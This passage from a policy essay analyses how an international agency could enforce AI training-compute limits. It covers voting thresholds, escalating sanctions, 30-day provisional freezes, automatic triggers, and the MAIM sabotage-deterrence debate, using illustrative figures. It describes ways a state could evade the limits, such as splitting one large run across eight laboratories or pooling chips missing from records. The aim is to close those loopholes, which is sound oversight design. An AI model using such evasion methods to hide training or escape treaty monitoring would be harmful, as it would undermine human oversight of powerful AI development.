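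The right sanction depends partly on what caused the acceleration. METR attributes about 80% of it to help from AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. If they are right, a chip embargo should slow a violator. If METR is right, a country under an embargo could keep improving its models with the AI assistants it already has, and losing access to the newest models at step 2 would hurt it more than it first appears.

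Even if AI's ability to do real work doubled only once a year, it would quadruple during a 24-month procedure, so drafters can conclude that two years is too long without settling on a doubling time.

### Staying just below the next step

Under the illustrative scale for the council of fifteen, late reports never lead past step 1, while a slight overrun leads to step 1 and a repeated one to step 2. A government that goes slightly over the limit every quarter would therefore stay at step 2 unless 11 members agreed that one more small overrun deserved step 3. They would find this hard to justify, since the latest overrun would be no worse than the one before.

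A large violation can also be split into smaller pieces. Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ operations and eight laboratories in one country each use 9 × 10²³, with each laboratory starting from the previous one's weights. No single run breaks the limit, but the final model has been trained with 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, more than DeepSeek-R1. War on the Rocks classes a hidden cluster of chips as a detection problem, and a run spread over several firms or jurisdictions as a problem of accounting and attribution. Inspectors could have complete records from all eight laboratories and still miss the violation if nobody added up the operations. The treaty should count operations per model, including those used for any earlier model it was built on.

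Gaps in records add up in the same way. A data centre that cannot account for 0.5% of its chips may just have bad records. But if ten data centres of the same size each have that gap, and someone has moved all the missing chips into one building, those chips could finish a forbidden run ten times as fast as the chips missing from one site.

### Deadlock at step 3

Any five members can block step 3, which needs 11 votes. In the earlier example, where members vote independently and are right 70% of the time, the council reaches 11 votes against a guilty country 52% of the time. If three members are allies of the accused and always vote no, the chance falls to 8.5%. It is 2% with four such allies and zero with five.

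A government that believes its rival is weeks away from a decisive advantage may not accept a failed vote. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that any state making an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI would face preventive sabotage by its rivals. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* explains the reasoning. A state that builds superintelligence either keeps control of it, and can then undermine its rivals' security, or loses control and endangers everyone. Rivals are in danger either way, so they would threaten or carry out cyberattacks on the project, and the threat alone might be enough to stop it.

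According to Longterm Wiki's summary, critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy object to MAIM because rivals may not be able to see what a project is doing, nobody has made clear how far a project can go before it provokes an attack, sabotage could escalate, and the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak. The first objection is especially strong for a concealed training run, since a state cannot threaten a data centre it has not found. The nuclear comparison is also weak on timing, because nuclear doctrine has a state retaliate after an unmistakable attack, while MAIM has it strike first, on a suspicion that may be wrong.

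Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. This is plausible for two or three powerful states. But most members of an agency could not sabotage an American or Chinese data centre, so they would have no recourse if the agency deadlocked. Supporters of MAIM also see it as a basis for cooperation and verification, and an agency could give worried governments better evidence. But an inspector's report that gives a suspected project's location would also help anyone planning to attack it.

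### Skipping steps and adding up points

The illustrative scale already removes one source of delay, because a concealed run starts at step 3. If each step took 60 days to adopt, a council that had to take the steps in order would need six months to reach step 3, while one that could start there would need two. The accused's allies would then argue about the grade of the violation, because calling a concealed run a "slight overrun" would keep it at step 1. The treaty can make this harder by defining the grades in numbers, for example by always counting an undeclared run of more than twice the limit as a concealed large run.

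For small violations, the agency could copy the penalty points that many countries put on driving licences. A late report might earn one point and a slight overrun three points. Twelve points within two years would bring a motion for step 3 before the council, even if no government wanted to propose it.

A government with four overruns in eight quarters would reach 12 points. Suppose an honest government accidentally overruns its limit in 10% of quarters, and a government testing the limits does so in 50%. Over eight quarters, the second government would have a 64% chance of reaching 12 points, and the honest one a 0.5% chance. A run of small violations is therefore good evidence of intent, even when each has an innocent explanation. In an agency with 100 honest members, about one of them would still reach 12 points every four years. A calculating government would also stop at three overruns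 in eight quarters, though this is better than an overrun in every quarter.

### Triggers that need no vote

An automatic trigger imposes a measure as soon as a specified event happens, so nobody has to accuse an ally or wait for a meeting. It works best for events that nobody can dispute, such as a missed deadline for admitting inspectors.

Automatic alarms based on measurements are riskier because real violations are rare. Suppose the agency monitors 1,000 data centres, each of which produces a false alarm once in 100 years. Suppose also that one concealed run takes place each year, with a 90% chance of being detected. The agency would get ten false alarms a year and about one real one, so only about one alarm in 12 would be genuine. Such an alarm should trigger a site inspection but no harsher response.

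Measures of AI ability make poor triggers, even though ability is what people worry about. The longest hacking task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours, and the newest models complete nearly all of the long tasks. If a treaty had set its trigger at 24-hour tasks on that test, no model could ever have met it, however capable it became.

### Five votes for thirty days

A provisional measure is a temporary restriction imposed before a finding. It lapses unless a larger majority confirms it. Scher and colleagues would let an official tighten the general limits for 30 days in an emergency. The measure proposed here applies to one country and needs five of the council's 15 votes. A low threshold is reasonable because missing a training run could do far more harm than a month's pause.

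Suppose the agency limits training runs to 10²⁷ operations, and a country has declared that a data centre with 100,000 H100s is for running existing models. An engineer there tells the agency that the chips have been training a new model for six months. At 40% of top speed, they would have done about 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations and would pass the limit in another 109 days. If the agency's procedure took eight months, it would finish long after the run had passed the limit.

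| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Five members sign a request that states the suspected violation and the evidence |
| 1 | Step 3 takes effect provisionally: exporters stop chip deliveries and large training runs halt |
| 2–25 | Inspectors seal saved copies of the model, check the logs, rerun samples of the work and interview staff |
| 25 | The technical body reports how likely it thinks the violation is |
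| 30 | The council votes; step 3 continues with 11 votes and otherwise lapses |

Engineers would slow the connections between groups of chips, leaving the data centre able to run existing models. If the host government refused to let them in, this would count as a refused inspection and automatically trigger the penalties for that violation.

Suppose the suspicion is true. Inspectors find the saved weights and training logs, and the technical body puts the probability of a violation at 95%. If 11 members vote yes, step 3 stays in force and the run never finishes. However, the partly trained model has already had more than half of its planned compute and may be powerful, and inspectors cannot be sure they have found every copy. If five allies block the vote, the freeze lapses and the run could finish a month late. The other members should then vote at once on step 1, which needs only eight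 votes and would keep inspectors in the building.

**The suspicion is false.** Inspectors match the chip-hours to ordinary customers by day 12, and the freeze ends that day. The country's laboratories have lost 11 days of large-scale training, and its chips arrive late. A full month's freeze would set the laboratories back about a quarter of a doubling at the four-month rate, making the longest tasks their systems could do about 16% shorter than without the freeze. The agency could compensate the laboratories from a common fund.

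**The suspicion is unresolved.** Five weeks of logs are missing, the operator blames a failed disk, and the technical body reports a 60% probability of a violation. Eleven votes are unlikely, but if the freeze lapsed completely, a guilty government would learn that destroying logs works. The agency can again fall back on Step 1, which keeps inspectors on site to check all new work while they investigate the old. The treaty should also make the loss of required records a violation, with a heavier penalty if someone destroyed them deliberately. The agency would then need to prove only that the records were gone before it could impose sanctions.

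A freeze with a known end date has a weakness that Finke identifies in longer agreements. Developers who expect a limit to lapse can use the waiting time to prepare, and everyone knows when to lobby. A laboratory could spend the 30 days cleaning data for its next run while its government lobbied five members of the council.

### A faction that keeps freezing

Without a further rule, the same five members could start a new freeze every 30 days and hold a country at step 3 all year, although that is supposed to take 11 votes. The leading AI power would be the obvious target. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so seven freezes in a row could erase the lead if China kept working. China's rivals on the council could also use repeated freezes against China.

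Limiting how many freezes each member can support is safer than limiting how many a country can face each year, because the country's allies could use up a per-country limit by requesting a harmless freeze early. If each member can support one freeze a year against the same country, a faction of five can freeze that country for only 30 days a year. Fifteen members could form three groups of five and impose 90 days, but all fifteen would have had to support a freeze.

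The council could also require more votes for each freeze within a year, from five for the first to eight for the second and 11 for the third. This would make it harder to stop a real second violation quickly, so the technical body might restore the five-vote rule when it certifies that the evidence is new. Governments that sponsor a freeze could also be required to accept an inspection of one of their own data centres. This would discourage frivolous requests, but it might also discourage a government that has good evidence and secrets to protect.

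These limits would still let governments time one freeze for the month before a rival's most important training run. Some abuse of this kind is probably unavoidable if freezes are to be quick. The freeze also gives a frightened government an alternative to sabotage, and the government needs only four partners to use it. If it cannot find four, its evidence may be weak, or it may be unwilling to show the evidence to anyone.

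### Cutting off every serious case at once

The agency could instead have a fixed rule that every serious case goes straight to step 4, the loss of general compute. This would be simple, and nobody could bargain over the penalty. But the council would still need a threshold for deciding which cases were serious, and neither a low nor a high one works well.

The table uses invented figures to compare the rules for 100 real concealed runs and 100 false suspicions. Before any inspection, each member independently judges a case correctly 70% of the time. Inspectors then confirm 70 of the real runs, wrongly clear five and leave 25 unresolved. They clear 75 of the false suspicions, wrongly confirm two and leave 23 unresolved. Each member has a 90% chance of voting for step 3 after a confirmation, and keeps its first opinion when the case is unresolved.

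| Rule | Real runs that lead to the sanction | Innocent countries sanctioned |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3 on 11 votes, without a freeze or inspection | 52 | Almost none |
| Freeze on 5 votes, then step 3 on 11 | 82 | 1, and 48 frozen for up to 30 days |
| Freeze on 5 votes, then step 3 on 8 | 94 | 2, and 48 frozen for up to 30 days |
| Step 4 at once on 12 votes | 30 | Almost none |
| Step 4 at once on 5 votes | Almost all | 48 |

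With a 12-vote threshold, the fixed rule would let 70 of the 100 real runs continue. With a five-vote threshold it would stop nearly all of them, but it would also disrupt hospitals and banks in 48 innocent countries. The freeze affects the same 48 countries, but they lose at most a month of training and chip deliveries.

After an inspection, the 11-vote threshold may be too cautious. Lowering it to eight would stop about 12 more real runs and sanction roughly one more innocent country, so 11 is better only if a wrongful sanction is more than about ten times as bad as a missed violation. The lower threshold would also make deadlock less likely, because blocking step 3 would take eight members instead of five. Someone who thinks that one concealed run could kill everyone might still choose a five-vote threshold, to catch the last six runs in every 100.
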